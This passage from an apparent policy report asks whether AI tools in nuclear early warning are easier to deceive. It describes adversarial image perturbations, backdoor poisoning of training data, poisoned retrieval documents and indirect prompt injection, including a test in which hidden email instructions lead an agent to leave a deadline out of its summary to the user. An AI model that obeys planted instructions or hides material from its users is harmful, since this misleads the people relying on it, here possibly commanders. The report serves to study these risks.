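Hays also warns against treating speed as the measure of success. Faster processing may tempt commanders to act before a second sensor has reported, a danger he compares with the pressures that led the American cruiser *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If a tool confirms a launch two minutes sooner, a president could use those minutes to consult more people or wait for the radars. But planners could instead set an earlier deadline for the decision, and then the tool would not improve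 anyone's chance of catching a fake.

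## Are AI tools easier to deceive than what they replace?

The continuity view holds only if AI tools accept fabrications no more often than the people and programs they replace. No public test has measured this on a nuclear warning or decision-support system, so the evidence comes from commercial models, laboratory experiments and a very large theft.

The answer seems to depend on the task. Language models are clearly worse than well-written conventional software at separating data from commands. How they compare with people is less clear, because researchers have rarely tested both on the same material.

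### Small changes to an image

An adversarial example exploits the way a classifier turns an image into a label. Let x be the image, as a list of pixel brightnesses, and f(x) the label that the classifier gives it. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where the size of d is at most e.

Size here can mean the largest change to any one pixel, and the attacker sets the limit e low enough that a person would see no difference.

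A simplified classifier shows why such tiny changes can work. Suppose it labels a picture "launcher" whenever a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values is above zero, and for this picture the sum is 5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The attacker raises or lowers every pixel value by 0.01, whichever reduces the sum. Each change reduces the sum by only 0.001, but together they reduce it by 10, to −5, and the label flips. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 0.1. A classifier that copes well with ordinary sensor noise can therefore still fail when an attacker designs the noise.

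Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that the same reasoning applies to them. In their best-known example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change that people could not see.

In these tests, the researchers edited the pixels directly. An attacker can seldom do that to another state's satellite images without breaking into its computers. An attacker can instead change the launcher itself with paint, netting or panels, but the pattern must then work in whatever picture the satellite takes. If T is the combined effect of angle, distance, sunlight, haze and the camera, f(T(x + d)) has to be wrong for most values of T. Fine detail disappears because one pixel in even the sharpest commercial satellite images covers about 30 centimetres of ground. A bolder pattern survives better but is easier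 for a person to notice. Paint also does little to change a radar image, which depends mainly on shape and material.

Physical attacks have nevertheless worked in experiments. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign in 2018, and a classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving car. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du et al., 2022) reports that printed patterns placed on and beside cars made it much harder for software to find the cars from above. But Lu and colleagues found in 2017 that a detector still recognised most altered stop signs once the distance and angle varied. The successful teams could practise on the model they were attacking. A foreign military would probably have to design its pattern against a substitute, and might never learn whether it had worked.

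People are hard to fool in this way if they have time to look, but other deceptions work on them. In 1999, Serbian forces drew NATO aircraft onto dummy tanks, and no machine learning was involved. Adding a classifier can make deception harder, because an adversary would need a disguise that fooled both the classifier and the analyst. That benefit disappears if the classifier decides which images the analyst sees. A militarily useful tool would probably do this, because its purpose is to search more images than any staff could.

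### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning can target a model's training data or the documents it consults later. Training data is exposed because language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains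 a certain trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data, or about one part in 620,000. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

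Any intelligence service could plant a few hundred web pages, but staff would notice at once if a tool produced gibberish. Teaching a model something subtler and more useful to an adversary, such as playing down reports of a particular missile unit, may take more documents or may not work reliably, and the experiment did not test this. The leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. In a related test with a backdoor that switched the model's language, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An attacker targeting a military tool would also have to guess which pages its developer will collect, and then get the trigger into the tool's input at a useful moment, perhaps years later.

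Developers usually adapt a general model to a specific job with a second, smaller round of training called fine-tuning. A military might do this with data from several contractors and screen each set before using it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with this approach. Poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data of a similar kind. A small model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned examples never showed the hidden behaviour, which was answering in German. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour, where the rate of harmful answers under the trigger rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent.

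Someone who tested the poisoned data by itself would have approved it. The language models in these experiments had only about 4 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown the effect in a model as large as one a military would use for analysis. Still, the result means that testing the finished model matters more in procurement than approving its ingredients one by one.

Conventional software can also contain a hidden backdoor, as in the SolarWinds attack, but an expert can in principle find the malicious code and delete it. The only reliable way to remove a backdoor that a model has learned may be to retrain the model on trusted data. In this respect, trained models are worse than the software they replace, even if attacks on them remain rare.

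### Poisoned documents and planted websites

Corrupting what a finished model looks up is easier and faster than corrupting its training data. The summariser in the opening example can be deceived if it finds the fake video, or an article about it, that night, even if it learned nothing false in training.

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false documents per question to a collection of millions, and language models searching that collection then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. The collection's size was little protection, because a search tool picks out the few documents that best match the question, and the researchers had written theirs to match. They knew the questions in advance, but an adversary in a crisis could guess some of what any staff would ask, such as whether missile units were moving.

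The best-known attempt to do something like this to the public is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. In 2024 they published some 3.6 million articles in dozens of languages but attracted very few human readers. Many researchers concluded that the articles were meant for search engines and AI models to collect. In early 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers.

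Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported a much lower figure in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent cited a site in the network. Part of the gap comes from the questions, since NewsGuard included leading prompts and prompts written as a propagandist might write them. Alyukov and colleagues also found that the chatbots mostly cited Pravda sites on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers attributed these citations to a lack of better sources and doubted that the network had manipulated the models.

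That explanation is reassuring for everyday use but less so for a crisis. Thousands of reliable articles discuss the causes of the war in Ukraine, but there may be none on whether trucks left a certain garrison on a Tuesday night. A false report could then be the best match available. A good human analyst would notice that the only source was an unfamiliar website, and a tool can be built to flag the same thing. Both chatbot tests are more than a year old, and companies have since replaced the models tested.

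A poisoned document is easier for defenders to fix than poisoned training. It remains in the collection, where investigators can find it, and deleting it solves the problem without retraining the model.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection works because software joins the developer's rules, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one sequence, and the language model generates its response from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to obey instructions only from the parts that have authority. But this obedience is a learned tendency, and a cleverly worded document can sometimes overcome it.

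Programmers protect databases by setting the command before any data arrives. If someone then types a command into the surname field, the database treats it as a surname, however it is worded. Nobody has found an equivalent protection for language models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of people attacking AI agents this way. The security company Gray Swan ran it as a competition, with support from the British and American government AI institutes and several leading laboratories. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the agent did something harmful and, in most scenarios, also kept any sign of it out of its reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. One message, disguised as marketing,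 contains instructions to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user has no reason to suspect that the summary is incomplete. The same failure in a commander's summariser could remove the one report that contradicted the fake video.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-step attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they succeed in real use.

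Those models are now about a year old, and newer ones resist human attackers much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the competition succeed less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To find out whether this meant the problem was solved, the researchers, at Google DeepMind, built 100 scenarios in which an agent was doing an ordinary task. They had a group of AI agents write the injections, with up to 320 attempts on each scenario. The results below come from their strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon.

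| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted through 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted through all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a connection to the developer. This makes them convenient for a closed network. The US military is unlikely to choose these three, but other nuclear-armed states might.

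Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety filters and other defences that Google normally places around its Gemini models, so the figures in the table are for the models alone, not Google's products. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as making a tutoring assistant record someone's blood pressure. Models often refuse an instruction because it looks dangerous, and the researchers wanted to test whether they would ignore one only because it came from a source they should not obey. Harmless-looking goals also make the test more relevant to a summariser, since an instruction to skip a paragraph does not look dangerous.

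The strength of the attacker made a large difference. Three earlier Gemini models failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts, while another copy of Argon broke it in 13 percent of scenarios. Better models therefore improve both attack and defense. A resistance score from this year is a poor guide to how a model will hold up against next year's attackers, which is a problem for militaries that take years to test and approve software.

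### Defences around the model

Developers can also put protection outside the model, as with Progent, a defence that limits which actions an agent may take regardless of the model's output. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent cut the average success rate of attacks on an open-weight model from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. Attacks that the testers had rewritten to get around it did no better, at 2.6 percent. Without the defence, attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time in a workplace messaging tool, 19 percent in a banking tool and never in an office tool. The rewritten attacks all followed a single handmade pattern, and a more capable attacker might do better. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve popular defences and raised success rates from almost zero to over 90 percent.

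A small part of the DeepMind study tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's own defences on. Attackers using GLM-5.3 broke the model in 6 of 80 scenarios, or 7.5 percent, within 25 attempts, and an older automated attack succeeded in 2 of 80. Resistance was far higher than the 1 percent in the table, but the attacker was also weaker, had far fewer attempts and faced different scenarios, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the defences.

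Limits on actions are a sensible protection against an AI agent that might delete files or send money. They offer less protection to a commander reading an AI-written summary, because the summariser is supposed to write text and can mislead without using a forbidden tool. Detecting that a summary omits a satellite image would require an independent way to determine what the summary should contain.

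People follow planted instructions as well. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 hospital employees over eight months. Between 1.8 and 30.8 percent of recipients clicked on the link, depending on the email, and over half of the staff had clicked at least once by the end. These rates are no better than those of the models in the Gray Swan competition. The two tests are too different to show whether people or models are easier to deceive, and intelligence analysts may be more careful than busy hospital staff. But the results do rule out the assumption that an AI tool replaces a reader who is never deceived.

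### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest hack in crypto history. One of Binance's AI tools played a part in the theft.

The attack began in June, according to the company's incident report, as summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and release its currency, downloaded a developer tool that someone had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they approached a second engineer, who was job-hunting, and pretended to recruit for an invented firm. The interviews, including a video call with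 someone posing as the firm's head, led to a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two more wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers, and within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of one currency. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

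In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says that the theft was novel because of the victim's use of AI, not the attacker's. He describes the other steps, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, as classic and says that none of them required a model. He also calls this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI. Segal has a commercial interest in the subject because Cybore sells a product that detects suspicious activity on video calls, but his account of the theft agrees with Binance's.

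The public accounts do not explain what the AI tool did. The attackers may have tricked it with a planted instruction, or they may have used it as the engineer would have, with the engineer's access. Only the first would be evidence that AI is easy to deceive. In the second case, the attackers deceived the person who opened the malicious file, not the AI tool.

An earlier theft shows that attackers do not need the AI. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer because conventional software showed them false data. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) lists malware that can change what users see on their screens as one of the hackers' capabilities.

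Both cases support the continuity view on how attackers get in. The Binance case also shows that an internal AI tool with wide access can help an intruder move between computers. An agent that queries several military databases would need similar access. But unlike any nuclear command system, a cryptocurrency exchange keeps its wallets connected to the internet so that customers can trade at any hour.

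### Mistakes without an attacker

If a tool often misreads ordinary material, an adversary can deceive it without a clever injection. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The Google researchers wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and repeated each question to measure consistency as well as accuracy.

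The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly, four times each. On this measure, the five averaged 85.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, which got 91.2 percent of single answers right, scored 63 percent. The measure is deliberately strict, because one wrong answer in sixteen fails the whole set, but this consistency would matter to a warning centre that asks the same kind of question all night.

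About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got wrong. Running a tool several times and comparing its answers would reveal many of the occasional errors but not the consistent ones. Once engineers find an error in rule-based software, they can correct it, although a hand-written program could not have attempted most of these questions.

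An AI judge attributed 73 percent of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. Longer reasoning helped models greatly with text and mathematics but very little with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its consistency score rose by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical tasks and by 3.1 points on visual ones. Another 8 percent of wrong answers came from models that solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise in the question. An analyst who asks a tool why missile units are deploying may therefore get an explanation even when no units are deploying.

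The study includes one of the few direct comparisons with people. Four people answered the first question in each set, with pen and paper, and were right 90.8 percent of the time. The 18 models averaged about the same on those questions, and the best models probably did better than the people. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, which raised the human score, and that at least one older model had failed, which lowered the models' scores. They didn't ask the people the same thing repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8 percent.

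Of the four broad types of question, visual questions were the easiest for people and the hardest for models. A military may therefore gain accuracy by replacing people with a general-purpose model to read long reports, but may lose accuracy by doing so to count launchers in photographs. However, Kelly and colleagues used everyday pictures and gave the models no tools for enlarging them. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled satellite images could do much better at its one task.

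Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a spatial puzzle but rarely failed the other three. This weakens the case for using several companies' models to check one another. An adversary that found a scene that confused one model would have a fair chance of confusing the others with it.

### Isolated and classified networks

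Intelligence agencies run their most sensitive tools on networks with no internet connection, and no public study has repeated any of these experiments on such a network. Some of the results should still apply. The clearest case is poisoned training data, because a commercial model has already learned from the public web before an agency installs it. The models' ordinary misreadings would also persist. Isolating the network would not protect against a pattern painted on a launcher, because the image would come from the agency's own satellite.

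The success rates for prompt injection apply much less well to a classified network. The attackers in the DeepMind study saw the result of each attempt and adjusted the next one. An adversary outside a classified network would not see the results. It could practice on a similar public model and hope that the attack also worked on the classified one, and some strategies in the Gray Swan competition did work on several families of models. But the best recent models resist nearly all of the attacks from that competition. A blind attempt on one of them would probably fail, though nobody outside government can say how likely failure is.

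Planted websites matter only if their contents cross the air gap. Staff who transfer the day's reporting could carry a hidden instruction across without seeing it. Whoever planted the instruction would also be taking a risk, because the text would stay in the file, and investigators who found it would know that someone had tried to interfere with their intelligence during a crisis.

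## Would people and independent sensors catch a false picture?

If the commander's summariser reports the fake video as real, a person may still doubt the summary, or other evidence may contradict it. Officers caught the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing their displays with the sensor data. The Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 had less data to compare and relied more on his own judgement.

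### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, near Moscow. The system reported a missile coming from the United States, then four more. Petrov had to judge whether the warning was real and tell the warning system's headquarters what he concluded. Headquarters reported to the general staff, who would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliation.

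The British think tank Chatham House has reconstructed what Petrov did, mainly from interviews he gave later. He first checked the readings from other satellites, and they matched. The computer also gave the warning its highest reliability rating. This made him more suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach that rating in that night's conditions. Poor weather prevented a visual check. With only minutes available, he reported a false alarm. He could not relax until the missiles' expected landing time had passed, about 23 minutes later according to the National Security Archive. Investigators later concluded that reflected sunlight had triggered the satellites' infrared sensors.

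Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and to come from more than one base. He also thought a sudden American attack was unlikely. He knew the equipment was unreliable, since the Soviet Union had rushed it into service and he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual. But the radars could not have detected the missiles until minutes after the satellites did, so at first the lack of a radar detection was little evidence of a false alarm.

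Petrov later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. If so, he must have weighed the consequences of each possible mistake, as well as the evidence, when he reported a false alarm. Chance also played a part, because Petrov was covering for a sick colleague who might have reasoned differently. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, met Petrov and thought nobody had trained Petrov to accept a computer's assessment as final.

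The evidence does not show that a different report from Petrov would have started a nuclear war, though popular accounts often imply it. The general staff and Andropov would still have had to decide whether to launch, and Chatham House reports that Soviet policy was probably to retaliate once under attack, not on a warning alone. Some historians think the satellite reports went to the general staff automatically, in which case Petrov was advising superiors who already had the alarm. The Soviet military kept the incident secret until the 1990s, so much of the story depends on Petrov's memory.

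### What an operator needs in order to doubt an AI assessment

Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, compare Petrov with a future official who receives an AI model's estimate that a launch is "94 percent probable". Petrov knew how his system worked and that it could fail, whereas the official would have a number from a model whose reasoning nobody could reconstruct.

The comparison is fair, though Petrov could not trace the fault that night either. He knew how the system usually behaved. A warning crew could learn the same about an AI tool by working with it for months and hearing the cause of each false alarm, but a president or adviser who sees the tool's output only in a crisis could not.

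Petrov could also see that the system was reporting five missiles from one base, which he would not have known if his screen had shown only a probability. An operator of an AI tool would need similar detail, a list of the sensors behind the assessment, and a way to contact at least one sensor site directly. The operator would also need permission to disagree and enough time to do so.

Petrov's reasoning would work less well against a deliberate deception. In 1983, sunlight happened to trigger a false warning of an implausibly small attack. An adversary who had read the published accounts could simulate several hundred missiles from several bases. A false attack of that size would be much harder to simulate consistently than a small one, but the test data that reached NORAD's displays in November 1979 looked like a full-scale attack.

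### The arithmetic of two alarms

An invented example shows how much a second sensor is worth. Suppose that the chance of an attack, before any alarm, is 0.001. Each of two sensors raises an alarm in 99 percent of attacks and in 1 percent of cases where there is no attack. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an attack is real after one alarm:

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.09, or 9 percent.

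The result is low because attacks are so rare that most alarms are false, even with a good sensor. If a second sensor also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, both probabilities are squared:

(0.001 × 0.99²) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99² + 0.999 × 0.01²) = 0.91, or 91 percent.

Now suppose both alarms come from one corrupted feed. The second alarm is a copy of the first and adds no information, so the correct answer is still 9 percent. An officer or a program that treats the alarms as independent will get 91 percent, about ten times too high.

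An adversary may also have a 5 percent chance of planting both alarms when there is no attack. Two false alarms then occur together in 5 percent of cases through deception, and in 0.01 percent of the remaining cases by accident, which makes about 5.01 percent:

(0.001 × 0.99²) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99² + 0.999 × 0.0501) = 0.02, or 2 percent.

The table shows the same results as counts in a million cases, of which 1,000 are attacks. The last row adds a milder problem, a shared fault that produces both alarms in one in 1,000 cases without an attack.

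| What the officer sees | Cases with an attack | Cases without an attack | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two independent alarms | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two alarms from one corrupted feed | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two alarms, with a 5% chance of planting | 980 | 50,045 | 2% |
| Two alarms, with a shared fault in 1 case in 1,000 | 980 | 1,099 | 47% |

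Two independent sensors with these error rates both give a false alarm in only one of 10,000 cases. A shared fault or a deception that is more common than that makes the warning much less reliable. If it occurs in about one case in 100, two alarms are no stronger evidence than one.

Nobody knows the true chance that an adversary could plant both alarms, and 5 percent is probably far too high for the core of the American system. But if that estimate is right, the officer would have good statistical grounds for dismissing a real attack, which would produce the same two alarms. A government planning a first strike would benefit if its rival stopped trusting its own sensors. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) warn that operators may make either mistake, trusting an AI system too much or refusing to act on it when they should.

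### Sensors that share an AI layer

If one AI model processes the data from both a satellite and a radar, the officer will see results that have passed through the same software. A fault or a planted item in that software could make the sensors appear to agree, even though they work on different physical principles. Dual phenomenology would still protect against false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds, but not against errors in the shared model. The combined warning could be no more reliable than that model, however good the sensors were.

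If officers compare the satellite and radar data before an AI tool summarises the result, they can still check one sensor against the other. If the tool combines the data first and gives them a single confidence score, they can't tell whether it came from two independent alarms or from one alarm counted twice. Using a separate model for each sensor would preserve some independence, although different models often share weaknesses.

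Militaries already combine data in this way for conventional war. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. It merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. There is no public evidence that one AI model processes both the satellite and the radar data for nuclear warning. As long as the radar data reached officers separately, the machine learning in FORGE, the new American satellite software, would affect only the satellite data.

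The same weakness underlies Lin's prediction in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system fed only sensor data would have treated the simulated attack of November 1979 as real. As in the example, the 1979 displays showed many alarms from one corrupted feed. The staff caught the error by bypassing the computer that processed the data, which an AI system could do only if it had its own links to the radar sites.

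Lin also describes a warning system in which software handles every step from the satellite data to a confident recommendation, and the national leader then decides. A human would be in the loop, but would have only the information the system supplied.

Saltini and Pan suggest estimating such risks with an event tree, a method engineers use for nuclear power stations. The tree starts with an event, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and gives each safeguard a probability of stopping it. Suppose an automatic check misses one false report in ten and a human check also misses one in ten. If their misses are independent, one false report in 100 gets past both. If the human sees only the automatic check's output, as many as one in ten could get past both.

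Saltini and Pan propose that governments agree on a limit, for instance a chance of accidental launch below one in ten million per year. The method suits accidents better than attacks. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails, but past failure rates are little help in predicting an attack, because an adversary would choose the moment when the safeguards were weakest. Saltini and Pan also accept that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify.

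### Experiments on automation bias

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students using it usually followed the recommendation, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

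A follow-up experiment in 2000 tested two remedies. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no more likely to notice what the aid had missed. Working in pairs reduced neither error. Training might therefore help a commander's staff question a false sentence in a summary, but it would help them less in noticing a missing satellite image. A second reader of the same summary might add little.

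Experience only partly protects people from accepting a false warning. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down although their other instruments showed no fire, and many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. Pilots who felt more accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

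In one of the largest experiments on a security task, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in images were friendly or hostile. Some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained officers.

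The best-known military evidence is from the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot air-defence crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Johnson notes in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that Army investigators found automation bias had contributed. The system had classified the British aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Time pressure probably made the mistake more likely, but equipment and communication problems also contributed, so the case cannot show how much time pressure mattered.

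No public experiment has given nuclear warning crews false assessments from an AI tool. The nearest evidence is a tabletop exercise by Wehsener and colleagues, in which officials trusted human advice more than a machine's. Johnson offers a way to reconcile this result with findings that people trust machines too much. People are slow to trust a new system, but they trust it more as it proves reliable, and may then keep trusting it when evidence shows that it is wrong. They may also put in less effort when they share a task with a machine, as people do in groups.

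### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during morning lessons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Agahi puts the number of children at 123 or more. The strike is relevant because several human checks failed to catch a false description of a building during a campaign that relied heavily on AI, although there is no sign that anyone planted false data.

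By late November the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation, so most of what the public knows comes from journalists and unnamed officials. Their accounts largely agree on where the error began. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but satellite images reviewed by NPR show that a wall separated it from the base by 2016 (Michigan Public, 2026). Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly took the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data without checking them against current images, according to Just Security. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems did not exchange information.

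AI's role in the strike is still disputed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former military officials and others who blamed the people who compile target lists. They thought the base had probably been on a list long before the war, and that AI was mostly helping to find unknown or moving targets. By November, O'Connor was citing media reports that blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

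Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but moved it into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. This fits the published facts, but nobody has shown publicly that the school received less scrutiny because of AI. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That figure does not show how long anyone reviewed each target, because many teams worked at once and staff had probably selected fixed sites such as the base well in advance. It is also unclear whether Maven ranked or recommended this target.

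Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the original mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But a tool can catch such an error only if someone uses it to check. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally requested an image comparison after noticing something odd, and an outdated record gave them little reason to request one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thought AI could speed up this kind of error if the military used it only to copy existing tasks.

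Military lawyers normally examine the target list, and reviewers check targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If all of them relied on the same old description of the building, their agreement did not independently confirm that it was correct. An adversary who altered such a record would benefit from the same weakness. Senior people would give a nuclear decision far more attention than one target among a thousand, but this would help only if some of them had information from another source.

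### Human scepticism, time and political context

Human staff have a good record with nuclear false alarms, including those of 1979, 1980 and 1983. In another false alarm, in January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine, and Russian nuclear forces reportedly went on higher alert for about eight minutes before standing down. Chatham House concludes from this case that countries need to share information about launches even when relations are good.

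The record is short, however. Even if people believed half of all serious false alarms, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of their rejecting four in a row. Also, no adversary designed any of these alarms to be convincing.

Soviet air defences made a fatal mistake 25 days before Petrov correctly judged his alarm to be false, during the same period of tension. A Korean airliner had strayed off course, and radar operators confused it with an American reconnaissance plane that had been flying nearby. A Soviet fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but controllers on the ground still ordered him to fire, and all 269 people aboard died. People made these errors without AI, so an AI tool does not have to be perfect to do better than people sometimes do.

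Having time to check is a stronger reason for optimism. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that American leaders discussed some of the most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis and later dropped them. A staff with days to work can ask an ally about the fake video, wait for the next satellite pass or find the original recording. The 15 to 30 minutes available after a missile launch are exceptional, although AI Frontiers expects manoeuvring hypersonic weapons to cut that to under ten. An adversary could also limit the time for checking by releasing a fake just before a decision was due, such as whether to disperse bombers overnight.

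AI Frontiers also argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to blindly follow an AI system's advice on nuclear use. That is a good reason to doubt that a president would obey the system's recommendations, but a weaker reason to expect the president to question its factual claims. A president could reject every option the system proposed and still believe a false report from it that missile units were deploying.

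Knowledge of politics can compensate for a bad sensor reading. In the earlier example, the chance of an attack was one in 1,000 before any alarm, and a single alarm raised it to 9 percent. If relations are calm and officers put the initial chance at one in 100,000, it takes two independent alarms to reach 9 percent. Sensors cannot supply this political knowledge, which Petrov used when he doubted that the United States would attack without warning.

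In a severe crisis, officers may already put the chance of an attack at one in 100, and two alarms would then raise it to 99 percent. Planted videos could push officers towards that initial estimate, so an adversary trying to simulate an attack would want to corrupt both the warning data and the leaders' view of the political situation. Those are separate tasks today, but they would be less so if the same AI model processed the sensor data and summarised the political reporting.

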